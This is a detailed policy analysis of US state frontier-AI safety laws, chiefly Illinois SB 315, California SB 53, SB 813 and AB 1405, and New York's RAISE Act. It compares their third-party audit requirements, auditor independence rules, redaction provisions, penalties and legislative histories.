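As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refers to outside evaluators in two places. A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of how involved third-party evaluators were.

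Neither provision requires a developer to give outsiders access. A company can apparently comply fully by stating truthfully that it used no outside evaluators. The rule presumably relies on customers, journalists and investors noticing such a statement, and on companies wanting to avoid making it. That may work while most of the leading companies use outside testers anyway, but it gives regulators no grounds to penalize a company that stops.

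The amendments also made the disclosure itself much thinner.

| | Committee text, July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| What the developer publishes about outside evaluators | Their results, how much access they had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | The extent to which they were involved |
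| Who has protection for reporting concerns | Employees, contractors and outside firms that assess risk | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |

Apart from the audit requirement, the third row may be the most important loss. One developer might let an evaluator test its model for three weeks with the safeguards removed and publish whatever it finds, while another allows two days with the ordinary product and keeps a veto over publication. Readers could have told these arrangements apart under the July text, but under the enacted law both developers could simply write that an outside firm tested the model for biological risks before release. A strict reading of "extent" might require more, but the law does not define the word.

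SB 53 also no longer protects outside firms, so an evaluator that finds a serious problem cannot rely on it to override the confidentiality terms in its contract.

SB 53's ban on false statements, which is backed by fines, is stronger than its audit clause. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But someone has to discover the falsehood, and the San Francisco Public Press pointed out that SB 53 gives the state no right to read the passages a developer redacts, a right that SB 1047 gave the Attorney General. Developers must also report serious safety incidents and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, though they write these documents themselves. Transformer therefore slightly overstated the case when it concluded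 that enforcement would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the approach as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators design later rules. This is a reasonable defence of the disclosure rules but a less persuasive reason to leave out audits, which would also have generated evidence that the companies did not control. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after the bill passed, repeated the working group's phrase "trust, but verify" but did not mention that the bill no longer required audits.

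### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Published accounts conflict on whether the version it passed still required audits.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July that New York's RAISE Act required independent audits of large developers' compliance, and called this arguably the most significant difference from SB 53. But the committee cited amendment A of the Assembly bill, A6453. New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time the sponsors amend it, so the bill could have changed again before the final vote.

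In September, while New York's passed bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill was stricter than California's law in several ways. Developers would have to report incidents that had not yet harmed anyone, and fines could reach $30 million for repeat offences. The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could read the redacted parts of a safety framework, except where federal law protected them. The Public Press also criticized California for deleting its audit requirement but did not say that New York had kept one, which suggests that the passed bill did not require audits.

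New York's sponsors most likely dropped the audits between amendment A and the June vote, and the California committee was probably reading an out-of-date text. Neither account gives a reason for the removal. The committee cited the RAISE Act's passage as evidence of the importance of auditing when it added its own clause, so it may have been relying in part on a precedent that no longer existed.

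New York revised the RAISE Act in 2026 through S.8828, a chapter amendment (a second statute that changes a bill the governor has already agreed to sign). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended act requires no independent audits and has no whistleblower provisions. Its definitions and revenue threshold closely match California's. The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the earlier amounts. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

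The law firm describes the result as a common template for state laws. The chapter amendment probably didn't restore audits partly because New York was aligning its law with SB 53, and California had already removed them from that bill. A common template lets developers prepare much of the same paperwork for both states, but it also means that a late deletion from a California bill can shape New York's law.

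### Michigan HB 4668 and other state bills

Michigan's House Bill 4668, proposed in 2025, also included an audit requirement for large developers. It had not become law by July 2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine counted California, New York and Illinois as the only states with comprehensive frontier safety laws. Of those three, only Illinois requires audits.

Other California bills of 2025 dealt with AI auditing more generally, including AB 1018 and AB 1405, both by Bauer-Kahan, and SB 420 by Senator Steve Padilla. The privacy committee noted that critics of these bills, like critics of SB 53, had complained that there were too few competent auditors to do the work.

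### Too few auditors and no settled standards

In public comments on the working group's draft report in March 2025, some commenters said that the field of outside evaluation was immature and lacked standards and a science of measurement. They also said that evaluators struggled to get access to the models they were supposed to assess.

In reply, the privacy committee delayed the audits until 2030, which it described as a four-year runway for the market. It also argued that governments should encourage markets that serve the public when ordinary economic forces do not create them. On this view, the mandate has to come before the market, because few companies pay for a strict audit that nobody requires. Few firms then learn to perform one, and legislators hear that there are too few firms to justify a requirement.

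The shortage of auditors matters less if few audits are needed. The San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53, with its revenue threshold at $500 million, covered five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The July version had a lower threshold and might have covered a few more. A state that needs five or ten audits a year needs only a few good teams, not an industry the size of financial accounting, although many people with the right technical skills presumably work for the developers or hope to.

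The same number weakens the committee's second reply. A new audit firm would have to recruit expensive specialists to compete for only five customers, and losing one could ruin it. Such a firm would find it hard to tell a developer that it had broken its promises. A mandate in one state would create some demand for audits, but not necessarily for independent ones. SB 53 called for an independent auditor but left each developer to hire its own.

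The complaint about standards is stronger, but its strength depends on the kind of audit. Auditors don't need a mature science of dangerous capabilities to check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but they do need something like one to say whether those tests would detect a model that could help to make a weapon. The committee had chosen the kind of audit that this objection affects least. Even so, "substantially complied" leaves room for judgement, and two auditors without shared standards could disagree about how many missed deadlines are too many.

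An audit law would help solve the access problem the commenters described. Evaluators couldn't get in because developers had no duty to admit them.

Delaying an audit requirement is useful only if someone prepares for it in the meantime. SB 1047 would have given a state agency until 2027 to write rules for auditors. The July version of SB 53 set a date and minimum qualifications for the audit team, but it assigned no one to write standards or accredit firms before 2030. A distant date also gives opponents several years to repeal a requirement before anyone who has experience with it can defend it. An audit firm would have been foolish to hire staff in July 2025 for work that might begin in 2030, and by September the bill no longer required audits.

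The committee argued that waiting was also dangerous and wrote that "reactive policies benefit no one except bad actors". That goes too far, because a requirement that takes effect before there are competent auditors can produce clean reports that mean little, and the public may take them as proof that a model is safe. But the critics did not say how many auditors would be enough, or which standards would have to exist first. Without such a test, they could make the same objection in any year. Illinois has set its first audits for 2028, two years earlier than the date California abandoned.

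## Illinois SB 315: the first enacted audit requirement

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues noted in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In most other respects the law follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Illinois has the only AI law in the country with a third-party audit requirement, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) described New York as requiring a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but that appears to be a mistake.

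### Which developers need an audit, and when

SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations to build a model and another 3 × 10^25 to refine it would exceed the threshold. To count as a large developer, a company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could need an audit when an equally small independent laboratory with the same model would not.

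SB 315 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (WTOP News gave the property damage threshold as $1 million.) The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

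The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the law as taking effect in two waves. Most provisions start on January 1, 2027. The duty to have a safety framework starts on January 1, 2028. The duty to have that framework audited starts on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and would need an auditor from April 1.

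The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor and to publish the results within 30 days of receiving them, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company that hired its first auditor late in 2028 might not publish a report until well into 2029.

### The auditor's competence and independence

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This is a fairly low bar, because the Act doesn't clearly require any such expert to work on the audit. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 was stricter, since it required at least one technical safety expert on the audit team. The Illinois audit report must list everyone who took part, so readers can partly check whether the team included such experts.

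Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the rules for auditing financial statements. An AI auditor could borrow much of their guidance on matters such as planning, evidence and documentation, but the rules don't cover how to tell whether a company tested a model properly.

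The Act has two rules on auditor independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any part of the auditor's fee depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest. Shares and loans clearly count, but a consulting contract between the two might not. The Act also does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or require a waiting period before an auditor's employee can take a job at the developer.

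### What the auditor checks and may see

The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duties, the transparency report that accompanies each new model, the periodic summaries of risk from internal use, a ban on false statements, and the rules on redaction. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor has no duty to examine them. A company that failed to report a serious accident to the state could still get a clean audit, unless it had promised in its framework to report such accidents.

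The ban on false statements could lead the auditor to look beyond the developer's documents. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company has told the public that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, an auditor checking compliance with this ban has to ask whether the company had good grounds for that claim, and the company's own test records may not be enough to answer the question.

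The access clause gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The auditor therefore gets at least the full framework, the full transparency reports and, from the second year, the full earlier audit reports. Because the redaction rules are part of Section 10, the auditor can also report redactions the developer made without a good reason.

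Beyond the published documents, what counts as "reasonably necessary" is as open to dispute as it is under the federal draft. Like SB 1047's clause, this one doesn't mention staff interviews or the model and its weights. An auditor would again find it easier to justify interviews than queries to the model. The best argument for queries would be that nobody can verify the company's published risk summary any other way.

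Nobody has clear authority to decide such a dispute short of a lawsuit. SB 1047 would have had a state agency write binding rules for audits, but the Illinois Act gives no agency that power. The auditor has some leverage because the report must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. If a developer refuses access to the model, the published report will probably show that nobody outside the company tested it.

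### The secrecy terms a developer may impose

The developer may impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act gives examples:

- restrictions on taking notes, and on copying, keeping or removing materials
- a requirement to review materials on the company's premises
- confidentiality requirements

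These terms are sensible for the most dangerous material, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, because a copy on an auditor's laptop could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues recommended similar arrangements for the most sensitive material in an audit.

But the developer can apply the same terms to ordinary files. An auditor comparing forty test results with a published summary needs to take notes. If the developer forbids this, the auditor can read every page and still be unable to defend the findings a year later, when the company disputes them or the Attorney General asks about them. The federal Obernolte–Trahan draft allows only "reasonable" protocols. The Illinois text omits that word, but each protocol must serve one of the listed purposes, and terms strict enough to prevent a real audit would presumably violate the access clause.

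The confidentiality terms could also stop an auditor from reporting concerns to the state. The Act prohibits contracts that prevent a "covered employee" from reporting dangers or violations to the authorities. It defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents, which seems to mean the developer's own staff. Another provision bars any employer from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of the Act, which would protect an audit firm's worker from retaliation by the firm. Neither provision clearly releases the firm from its confidentiality terms with the developer.

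### The audit report and its readers

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10, identify and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls and disclose the audit team's conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

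Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model in release, plus five years.

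DLA Piper concluded that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, and the text supports that reading. The agency and the Attorney General may request access to the report, but only "with redactions", and the clause refers to the same list of permitted redactions that applies to the public copy.

The clause's history also supports this reading. The Illinois General Assembly's first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 11, would have given the state the report on request "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". That came close to SB 1047, which gave California's Attorney General the unredacted report. Eight days later, Edly-Allen filed a replacement, the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), whose wording is now law. Because lawmakers dropped a text that gave the state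 nearly full access, a court would be unlikely to read that right back into the law.

However, the Act exempts from the state's public records law "any unredacted version" of an audit report that the agency or the Attorney General possesses, and any of the auditor's working papers that reach them. This suggests that the state could hold such documents, but it need not imply a right to demand them, since a developer could hand them over voluntarily or the Attorney General could obtain them in a lawsuit.

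The second detail is more useful to the state. Officials already receive the public version automatically, so a right to request the same document would be pointless. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a request must produce a copy with fewer redactions. Redactions have to be *necessary*, and a passage that would reveal a trade secret if published online may not do so if sent only to a government office that the public records law does not cover. This is a decent argument, but the developer initially decides what to redact, and the Attorney General would probably have to sue to test it. DLA Piper is therefore correct that there is no explicit right, though the law gives the state some basis for seeking a fuller copy.

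### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's main penalties, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue. The penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if it fails to have an audit, publish the required documents or comply with its own framework, or if it makes false statements.

Illinois therefore fixed a weakness in SB 1047, under which a developer that skipped the audit would usually have paid nothing. But the fines are small for the companies concerned. A $3 million fine would take 0.03 percent of the annual revenue of a developer that brings in $10 billion. The Act also does not count each day without an audit as a separate violation. It does, however, let the emergency management agency fine a large developer $1,000 for each day that its disclosure statement is missing.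 From 2027, large developers must file this statement, which lists their owners and contacts, every year and pay a share of the cost of running the law.

Unlike SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53, the Act contains no penalty for auditors. An auditor who certifies a false report might be sued for fraud or lose a professional licence, but only under other laws.

The audit also makes the other penalties easier to enforce. A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, and the auditor's report must describe every material deviation. A candid report could therefore give the Attorney General the evidence needed to file a case, if the relevant pages are not redacted.

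### How the bill passed in sixteen days

SB 315 had been dormant since April 2025. Edly-Allen replaced its whole text on May 11, 2026, and the final vote came on May 27. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. All five senators who voted no were Republicans, but many other Republicans signed on as sponsors.

Months of private negotiation came before that short public phase. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Springfield and took part in the talks. Edly-Allen had been sponsoring the Senate version of a stricter bill, HB 4705, which would also have required large developers to report incidents involving children and have child protection plans for their chatbots. She dropped it for SB 315 after what she called "recommendations and red lines"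 in the negotiations. Anthropic had also supported the stricter bill, so the red lines about children were probably not Anthropic's.

Both companies then publicly supported SB 315, which already included the audit requirement. OpenAI's reasons had more to do with aligning state laws than with auditing. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told a Senate committee that the company preferred federal rules but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in setting a common direction, WTOP News reported. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A company that must comply with all three states' laws benefits considerably if the requirements are nearly the same. OpenAI later called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency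 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, praised its "enforceable accountability".

The trade groups objected mainly to the audit. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, complained that Illinois had broken the understanding that all three states would follow one framework. He also called the audit an expensive requirement for startups with few or no lawyers, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The second complaint is mistaken, because the bill doesn't require an audit of companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Kudon replied that $500 million would soon not be very much money in AI, which may be true, but a company with that much revenue can afford a lawyer.

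TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, another technology trade association, wanted the legislature to remove the audit, or at least to study first whether anyone could perform it. In NetChoice's testimony to the House, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) argued that the bill required audits for which neither the auditors nor the standards existed. Her case is considerably weaker against the enacted law, which does not contain some of the provisions she attacked, including a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. She argued that no auditor could judge what is unreasonable, but the Illinois auditor has to judge only whether the company did what the law and its own framework required.

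Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that lawmakers and legal staff had looked into the supply of auditors and found small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). He did not name any firms, and his answer did not cover standards, which Bos had also asked about.

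John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, raised the objection that changed the bill. At the first committee hearing on May 13, he said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. He was right, since the text then required only that the auditor follow best practices. The following week's amendments drew on requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that had helped to shape the bill. Schweikert does not say which group requested which change.

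| | Text of May 11 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Auditor | Must follow best practices | Must also show competence and have no financial interest in the developer |
| Developer's secrecy terms | None mentioned | Limits on notes and copies, on-site review, confidentiality |
| Violations in the report | Any that the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
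| State's copy on request | Redactions only where federal law requires them | The redactions allowed in the public copy |
| What a federal standard could replace | Incident reporting | The whole Act, if the federal standard requires equivalent audits |

The changes to the auditor's qualifications strengthened the clause, while those to secrecy, reporting and state access mostly favoured the developers. Under the change in the last row, developers might be able to follow one federal standard instead of the Act, but a testing agreement with CAISI would not be enough, because it does not require a company to undergo an audit. A year earlier in California, OpenAI had asked for an exemption based on such an agreement.

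Curran became a co-sponsor on the day the House passed the bill. The audit probably survived because OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, were willing to accept one in return for a common standard, and because Republicans who might have removed it got the auditor requirements they had asked for. That the companies had weakened the audit does not fully explain its survival, since both had endorsed the May 11 text, which gave the state more.

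### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

Auditors' financial dependence on developers may be a bigger problem than their skills, which Curran worried about. The developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. It also has good reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because each material deviation in the report could lead to a fine.

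The Act's defenders can cite its ban on fees that depend on the result, its requirement to disclose conflicts of interest, and its requirement that a named auditor sign the report. A company that wants to reassure its customers might also choose a respected firm, since a certificate from an unknown one would do little to reassure them. And public companies have long paid the accountants who audit their books.

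Illinois has no equivalent of the federal board that inspects the firms that audit American public companies and can punish them for poor work. Congress created that board in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from the company. In Illinois, no official licenses, inspects or fines AI auditors, and because the state sees only a redacted report, officials would find it hard to notice that an auditor had been too lenient.

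The two kinds of firm that Didech mentioned would also have different reasons to please a developer. A small specialist firm would be badly hurt by losing one of its few possible clients. A big accounting firm could easily survive the loss of an audit, but it might hope to sell the same developer tax advice or consulting, and the Act does not clearly forbid that. The ban on result-based fees deals with neither case, because a developer that dislikes an audit can hire a different firm the next year without writing any penalty into the contract.

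The objection is therefore strong. The Illinois rules stop crude forms of corruption but leave auditors dependent on their clients for business. One remedy would be a licensing system, which the federal FRONTIER Act proposes. A less burdensome one would have been to keep the provision in the May 11 text that gave the state access to the audit report, so that someone other than the client could check the auditor's work.

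### Does a compliance audit make anyone safer?

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". Some people, including Scott Wisor, the policy director of Secure AI and a supporter of the bill, have objected that those standards may be poor. Wisor told WTOP News that a company could do everything in its framework, and an evaluator could confirm it, while the model was still risky to release. He called the law a huge step forward and said the next step should be more outside judgement on whether models are ready for release.

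The Illinois Act requires the auditor to check whether a company followed its own rules, but not whether those rules are adequate. For example, a company whose rule is to block a release only if the model answers all twenty questions about pathogens correctly would pass the audit as long as it followed that rule.

The law also lets the company change its rule. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Suppose the company had set its limit at eighteen correct answers. It could raise the limit to twenty on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new version and its justification four weeks later, and an auditor might well find that it had complied throughout. The public would at least learn of the change, and an unconvincing justification could embarrass the company.

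Supporters reasonably reply that a compliance audit helps outsiders judge the published framework, even though the audit itself doesn't assess safety. Without one, a critic who reads the framework can't tell whether the staff follow it. Once an auditor has confirmed that the company uses the twenty-question rule, biologists can say publicly that the rule is far too weak. But outsiders can only judge a rule they can see, and the company may redact its thresholds if it can justify doing so on public safety grounds.

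The reply is also weaker when the framework is vague. The July version of SB 53 would have required the framework to be specific and the auditor to list any parts too unclear to check. Illinois adopted neither provision. A developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and it has one more reason to promise little because it can be fined for breaking its own framework. An auditor can recommend clearer wording, but the developer doesn't have to accept it.

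The audit should catch a company that breaks clear promises, and no other American law currently requires an outsider to check for this. It will do little about a company that makes weak promises and keeps them. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the real question was whether laws like this one lead to stronger rules or lock in a modest standard for the long term. By January 1, 2029, the emergency management agency must send the governor and the legislature a report with any changes it recommends. That report is an opportunity to strengthen the rules, but some of the first audit reports may not have reached the agency by then.

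## California SB 813 and AB 1405: approving auditors without requiring audits

In September 2026, two months after Illinois enacted its audit requirement, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) with expertise in assessing the risks of AI. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct.

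### Competing private regulators

The idea behind IVOs goes back to at least 2019, when Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed what they called regulatory markets for AI. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these private regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. The proposal was meant to work even though legislators move slowly and government agencies struggle to hire experts.

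Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of system, sponsored SB 813. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter from the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, supported SB 813 and AB 1405 as companion bills. The idea has spread beyond California. TechNet, which opposed SB 813, complained about an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and the federal Obernolte–Trahan draft would also license IVOs.

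SB 813 never included the compulsory part of Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Its first version tried to attract developers with a reward instead.

### Legal protection in return for a certificate

SB 813 was a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records until McNerney replaced the whole text in March 2025. According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Applicants would have had to submit a plan for reducing risks that included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. A designated organization could have certified models and applications, and would have had to withdraw the certificate from any that no longer met its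 requirements.

Certification would have given a developer an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". Suppose a certified model steers a warehouse robot into a worker, who sues the developer. The developer could have defeated the claim by showing that the model was certified at the time of the accident, even if the worker had good evidence that the developer had been careless.

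The protection then shrank:

| Version | Who approves the private body | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate is a defence to liability |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person can rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None specified |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
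| Signed law | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Under the May 2025 version, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the worker proved otherwise, probably with documents that only the developer held. Under the signed law, the court makes no such assumption. The developer can tell the jury about an audit, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The worker can presumably also use the audit, especially if it listed a fault in the robot's controls that the developer never fixed.

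The first reduction in the protection probably came from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on April 29, described the protection as "civil immunity". The committee voted 10 to 0 for the bill, and the version with the weaker protection is dated May 1. That version also required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules for the certifying bodies, which the March text had not done.

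It is less clear why the presumption also disappeared. The bill was still in the Senate's appropriations committee in July 2025. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) had warned of possible costs to the Justice Department, which would have had to choose the certifying bodies, and to the trial courts. By January 2026 the presumption was gone, the bodies had become IVOs and a new commission would designate them. Giving that job to a commission spared the Justice Department the work, but McNerney could have done so and kept the presumption.

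The case against the presumption was strong, because it would have made an injured person bear much of the loss from a certifier's mistake even though the developer had chosen the certifier. Even the Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, which supported the bill's voluntary approach, urged caution about who would certify that companies were making a good-faith effort. Limiting the right to sue also draws opposition that setting auditors' qualifications does not. These are plausible reasons for dropping the presumption, but Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a long July analysis that lists the bill's supporters and opponents, doesn't mention the abandoned protection.

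The wording about relevant but not conclusive evidence came from that committee's own amendments, which it attributed to "stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone.

### The commission that disappeared

The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write two sets of standards. A minimum compliance standard would have told auditors how to check whether an AI system met the requirements of state law. An advanced safety standard would have covered systems that substantially exceeded those requirements. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the Assembly committee called "super-auditors", would have specialised in applying the advanced standard.

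The advanced standard would have required an adequacy assessment. The commission would have had to include criteria for judging whether a developer's safeguards were good enough and whether the remaining risk was appropriate, given the likelihood and severity of harm. Meeting the standard would have been voluntary, and the company with the twenty-question pathogen rule would have struggled to do so.

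The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or binding, and whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure. TechNet said that a Californian definition of exceeding compliance would add to a patchwork of state requirements. The Chamber's first point is good, but a commission can hire staff and consult specialists, and the Assembly committee suggested working groups for that purpose.

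The legislature deleted the commission and both sets of standards but kept the working groups. The Senate passed the final bill 37 to 0 on August 30. It had passed an earlier version 31 to 7.

The bill changed substantially between June and its signing. The June version would have had the state write a voluntary test for developers. The signed law instead tells an agency to decide which private bodies are competent to assess risks, mostly by methods those bodies propose.

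### What the signed law asks of an IVO

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The law sets no deadline for designating one.

An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses, and how it manages conflicts of interest. The phrase "in operation" suggests that the legislature was thinking mainly of systems already in use, so the agency may have to decide how far the criteria apply to testing before release.

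An IVO may accept payment from the developer at reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer may not control the IVO's conclusions, and the IVO may not depend on the developer for operations or management. An earlier text from 2026 also ruled out *financial* dependence. Read strictly, that might have stopped an IVO from earning most of its income from one developer, or from taking the developer's money at all. The signed law drops the word "financial" from the test of independence and instead requires that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgement. That is much harder for an official to check than a share of revenue.

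The agency's suspension procedures must take account of false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, departures from appropriate standards, security lapses, and any other conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods and describes changes in its governance, relevant funding sources and the information in its application. It need not include findings about any developer. The IVO may redact the report on the same grounds as a developer in Illinois, such as protecting trade secrets, and must likewise describe and justify the redactions in any published version. It must keep the redacted information for five years. These rules protect confidential details of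 the IVO's methods but don't settle who may read an assessment of a developer's model.

The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will therefore help identify the standards that their own assessors follow. They employ many of the people who know how these models behave, so useful standards would be hard to write without them, but they also have an interest in standards that they already meet.

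### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025 as an enrolment scheme for auditors that would start in 2027. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on it. The committee held the bill on August 29, 2025, the same day that its Assembly counterpart approved SB 53 without an audit requirement. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, by which time Bauer-Kahan and McNerney had announced that their two bills would work together.

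The signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to open a public AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. An auditor must list its accreditations, the standards it applies and the California laws under which it works. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a statement that the state does not endorse the auditor.

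Annual fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the agency's 2025 estimate still held and 50 firms had to pay the whole cost, each would owe between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but it would strain a specialist firm with ten employees. The fees could be lower, because the legislature can pay part of the cost from other funds and the revised scheme may cost less to run.

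The rules on conduct go further than those in Illinois. An auditor may not audit its own work, so a consultancy could not design a company's safety controls one year and certify them the next. Staff may not seek a job with a client while working on its audit. The firm also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The audit team as a whole must have the expertise the audit requires, whereas Illinois doesn't clearly require an expert to take part.

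Under certain conditions, licensed accountants can meet the requirements for independence and report contents by following their own profession's rules. This favours the large accounting firms, which know those rules well, although the rules don't cover how to test a model.

The law changed considerably after the 2025 drafts, which LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405 Compare Versions* (2025) reproduces:

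| | Draft of April 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2029 |
| Confidential information | The auditor may disclose it only with the client's written consent or in listed cases | No general rule |
| Taking a job with the client | Forbidden for 12 months after the audit | Forbidden during the audit |
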